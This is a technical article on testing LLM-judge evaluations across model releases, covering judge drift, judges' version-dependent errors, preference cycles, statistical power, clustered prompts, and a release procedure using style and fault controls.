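Rescoring the old answers with the new judge cancels a shift that affects all scores equally, but not one that depends on quality. The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so the same difference in quality produced a larger difference in scores. A fixed limit such as "no more than 0.2 points worse" would therefore have become stricter.

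Zhang and Yang suggest testing a replacement judge with about 200 calls on examples of known quality. They would reject it if more than half its scores are the same or if it barely separates good examples from bad. If the old and new judges' rankings differ by more than either judge's rankings change on a rerun, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, the team can recalibrate. They chose these thresholds by convention after seeing some of their data, so these are a starting point.

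### A frozen judge can still favour one version

*Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of answers with human labels and having the judge score them repeatedly. Since the answers stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. But this check can't reveal whether the judge makes different mistakes on the new version's answers.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that a judge's errors often differ between the old and new versions of an agent. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged code patches one at a time as resolving an issue or not, and software tests supplied the reference result. Each model judged 20 pairs of old and new coding agents, for 60 combinations of judge and pair. In 32 of them, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement but the tests did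 not. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the old and new agents both solve 60% of their tasks. The judge accepts 90% of the correct patches from either agent, but it accepts 20% of the old agent's failures and 35% of the new agent's, because the new failures look more convincing. The judged success rates are

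$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 62\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.35 \times 0.4 = 68\%.$$

The new agent seems six points better although it solves no more tasks. A team might try to correct its result using the error rates it measured on the old version:

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 68.6\%.$$

That makes the error 8.6 points instead of 6. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The team needs fresh labels on both versions' answers to the same tasks.

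When a judge disagrees with a benchmark, the judge isn't always wrong. In a customer-service test, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's reward ignores. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the habit matters to customers.

Li tested only judges that saw one answer at a time. A failed answer that looks more convincing might do just as well in a direct comparison, so switching to pairwise comparison would not obviously help.

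### Cycles and chains of comparisons

A team that compares each version only with the one before it assumes that if version C beats B and B beats A, then C also beats A. Circular preferences, where A beats C instead, break that assumption. The two Llama 3 judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested produced them in 8.5% and 6.0% of instruction-following samples, slightly less often than overall.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often the judge's preferences were inconsistent, and how this depended on the gaps between the models. They used prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models with a fixed opponent, and ran every comparison in both orders. The table gives the share of prompts with inconsistent preferences.

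| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between them | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| One clearly ahead, the other two close | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| Two close, one clearly behind | 3.98 | 22.86 |
| All three close | 8.45 | 20.87 |

When three models are compared in pairs with no ties, there are eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A judge that picked winners at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them only slightly less often. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most common when all three models were close, as successive versions of one model usually are.

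Newer work suggests that the rate of cycles depends heavily on the question and the judge. In *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026), models judged which of two licences was more permissive, and only 1% of about 130,000 groups of three formed cycles. That question has one fairly clear criterion, unlike "which answer is better?". On SummEval's news summaries, *Who can we trust?* found large differences among judges. Its statistical model estimated that judges with more cycles were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.90.

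Counting cycles is therefore a way to spot a poor judge without human labels. But a low count doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle.

Cycles on single prompts mostly disappear when preferences are averaged over many prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all their prompts and found no cycles among 20 models. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. These discrepancies were enough to change rankings. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout.

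For a chain of releases, small undetected losses are probably a bigger risk than cycles. Suppose each of five updates wins only 47% of comparisons with its predecessor. A test on 500 prompts would detect a loss that small only about a quarter of the time. If the losses add up as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, by adding the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of each step, the sixth version would win only

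$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.53/0.47)^5} \approx 35\%$$

of comparisons with the first. Each release might pass, although the model had become clearly worse.

To catch this, a team can also compare every release with one frozen baseline. The baseline will eventually become too weak, because a version that wins 96% of comparisons is hard to tell apart from one that wins 95%. The team then needs a new baseline, and should use both for at least one release to link the two sets of results.

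### What six versions cost

Scoring six versions separately takes six judge calls per prompt. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 30 calls, because six versions form 15 pairs. If one version is the frozen baseline, comparing the other five only with it, in both orders, takes ten.

| Method | Six versions, one prompt | Six versions, 500 prompts | Adding a seventh version, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
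| Separate scores | 6 | 3,000 | 500 |
| One frozen baseline, both orders | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 30 | 15,000 | 6,000 |

Xu, Ruis and colleagues make fewer comparisons than a full tournament by choosing opponents close to the new model's estimated strength. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so a seventh version would need three opponents (3,000 calls) instead of six. In their tests, the resulting rankings agreed with human rankings almost as well as those from the full tournament.

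For a single release, however, both formats need the same number of calls. Scoring the old and new answers with the same judge takes two calls per prompt, and so does comparing them in both orders. A team can therefore run both formats on 500 prompts with 2,000 calls, although the comparison calls cost somewhat more because the judge reads two answers in each.

### How small a drop a test can detect

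Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, treats the prompts as a random sample of all the prompts that could have been in the test. The average difference between two versions would change somewhat with another sample, and the standard error measures by how much. Let $d_i$ be the new version's score minus the old version's score on prompt $i$. For $n$ prompts, the standard error is

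$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}(d)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and the smallest true difference that the test will usually detect is

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$.

With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the differences, the standard error is 0.054 and $\delta$ is about 0.15 points. For pairwise comparisons without ties, each prompt counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the versions are equal, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The test can usually detect a shift of about six percentage points, such as a win rate of 44% instead of 50%. If 20% of comparisons end in ties and each tie counts as half a win, the detectable shift falls to 5.6 percentage points.

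These two thresholds don't represent the same loss of quality. If the differences in score follow a normal distribution, a drop of 0.15 points means the new version scores lower on 55% of prompts. If comparisons recorded only which version scored higher on each prompt, a test with 500 prompts would detect the drop 60% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 800 prompts. The comparisons are less sensitive here because they count a loss of three points the same as a loss of a tenth of a point.

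This assumes that the judge detects the same differences in both formats. If its scores often tie, comparisons may be more sensitive. A team can test this by running both formats on an old release that it knows was worse.

The calculation also depends on pairing the scores prompt by prompt. Suppose each version's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.68 because some prompts are hard for both. The per-prompt differences then have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the team ignored the pairing and compared only the two overall averages, the smallest detectable drop would rise from 0.15 to 0.27 points.

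Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which may write a better or worse answer each time. In an example by Miller with 198 pass-or-fail questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that noise from the model's varying answers is typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. Sampling more answers requires more judge calls, but a team with few prompts may find it easier than getting new prompts.

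### When the prompts are not independent

The formula treats every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. If the 500 prompts are 50 questions in ten versions each, a weakness on one question may lower ten scores at once, so the test provides much less evidence than 500 unrelated prompts would.

Miller accounts for this by treating related questions as a cluster. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the correct standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.88 times the simple one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was about three times the simple one. If the factor of 1.88 applied to the 500 prompts, the smallest detectable drop would be 0.28 points for scores and about 12 percentage points for comparisons. Miller measured these factors on one model's score, and they may be smaller for the difference between two versions.

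Many teams probably overestimate how precise their tests are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small. A team whose standard errors were that far off might believe it could detect a drop of 0.15 points when the smallest drop it could detect was between 0.25 and 0.38.

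Testing many things at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that checks 20 categories of prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one alarm even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

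### A procedure for one release

The steps below combine these safeguards. No study seems to have tested them together.

1. Freeze the judge, its prompt, the rubric and the test prompts, and record the exact version of each. Choose which format will decide the release. Otherwise, the team may be tempted to choose whichever one the new version passes.
2. Collect answers from both versions under the same settings. Use code for anything a program can check, such as required words, valid data formats or working software.
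3. Prepare three sets of controls. The first contains old answers restyled to match the new version's tone, length and formatting. The second contains old answers with a known fault, such as a missing step or a false claim. The third is a second batch of ordinary answers from the old version.
4. Set the tie band, the largest acceptable drop and the results that the controls must show, before looking at any result for the new version.
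5. Have the judge score the old answers, the new answers and the controls in random order. Also have it compare the new answers and the controls with the old answers, in both orders.
6. Look at the controls first. If the judge doesn't mark down the faulty answers, it can't show that the new version is free of similar faults. If it finds a clear difference between the two ordinary batches from the old version, the test has an error in it somewhere.
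7. Apply the failure rule, and send the prompts on which the two formats disagree to people.

For the decision in step 1, scores suit tasks with clear criteria, such as following a format, while comparisons suit open-ended tasks or tasks where the scores have bunched near the top.

The second ordinary batch also helps set the tie band. If 90% of the score differences between the two batches are no larger than half a point, a band of half a point will treat most random variation as a tie. The band should be used only to pick out individual prompts whose results deserve attention. The release decision should use the average of the exact differences, because the band would count a general decline of 0.3 points as a tie on many prompts.

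The failure rule needs some care because failing to find a drop doesn't prove there was none, and a small test almost never finds one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this problem by fixing in advance how large a difference counts as negligible. A release team can do the same with the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured difference, or about 0.105 points in the example.

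Suppose the team accepts a drop of up to 0.15 points. These invented results show the three possible outcomes.

| Measured change (points) | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.125 to 0.085 | Pass, since the whole interval is above −0.15 |
| −0.10 | −0.205 to 0.005 | Undecided, so test more prompts |
| −0.30 | −0.405 to −0.195 | Fail, since the whole interval is below −0.15 |

A version that is exactly as good as the last one has an 80% chance of passing this test. A stricter limit of 0.10 points would lower that chance to less than half, unless the team added more prompts.

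In step 7, a disagreement means that one format favours the new answer and the other favours the old one. These cases are worth checking by hand because at least one format must be wrong. People should also check a random sample of the other prompts, since both formats can make the same mistake. Unlike the disagreements alone, that sample gives an unbiased estimate of the change.

The judge's verdicts add little precision to such a sample. In Li's study, adding them to the reference results for 80 tasks narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%. If one version succeeds and the other fails on 20% of tasks, the interval from 80 labels would extend about ten percentage points on each side of the estimate, or about nine with the judge's verdicts included. A small human sample can therefore detect only large regressions.

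### When restyled old answers win almost as often

Suppose a new version wins 58% of 500 comparisons with the old one. The 95% interval runs from about 54% to 62%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. A team without controls would probably announce an improvement.

But the team also had a model rewrite the old answers to match the new version's more confident tone and longer format, without changing their content. The restyled answers won 57% of comparisons with the originals. Style alone evidently raises an answer's win rate, and it could account for nearly all of the new version's lead.

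Subtracting 57 from 58 suggests a one-point improvement, but if the two results are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +7 points. The Bradley-Terry model gives a similar estimate, predicting that the new answers would win about 51% of comparisons with the restyled old ones.

The team should run that comparison instead of relying on the prediction, because judges' preferences don't always carry over from one pair to another. If the new answers win about half the time, the original lead came mostly from style. If they still win 58%, they probably have better content, and the restyling appealed to the judge for a different reason.

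The team should also rerun its code checks on the restyled answers and have people read a sample, because the rewriting model might have corrected an error or dropped a required detail. A neutral edit by the same model would show whether the judge favors that model's prose regardless of the restyling.

Suppose the new version's average score is 0.02 points higher than the old one's, with an interval from −0.085 to 0.125. The new version passes a test that allows a drop of 0.15 points, because even the low end of the interval is a smaller drop than that. The team can release it as no worse than the old version, but has no good evidence that the content is better. Users may still prefer the new style, but the team would have to ask them to find out, since this judge can't show it.

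The same control can also reveal a regression that the win rate hides. If the restyled old answers had won 65% of their comparisons, against the new version's 58%, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that the new version wins only about 43% of comparisons with the restyled old answers.
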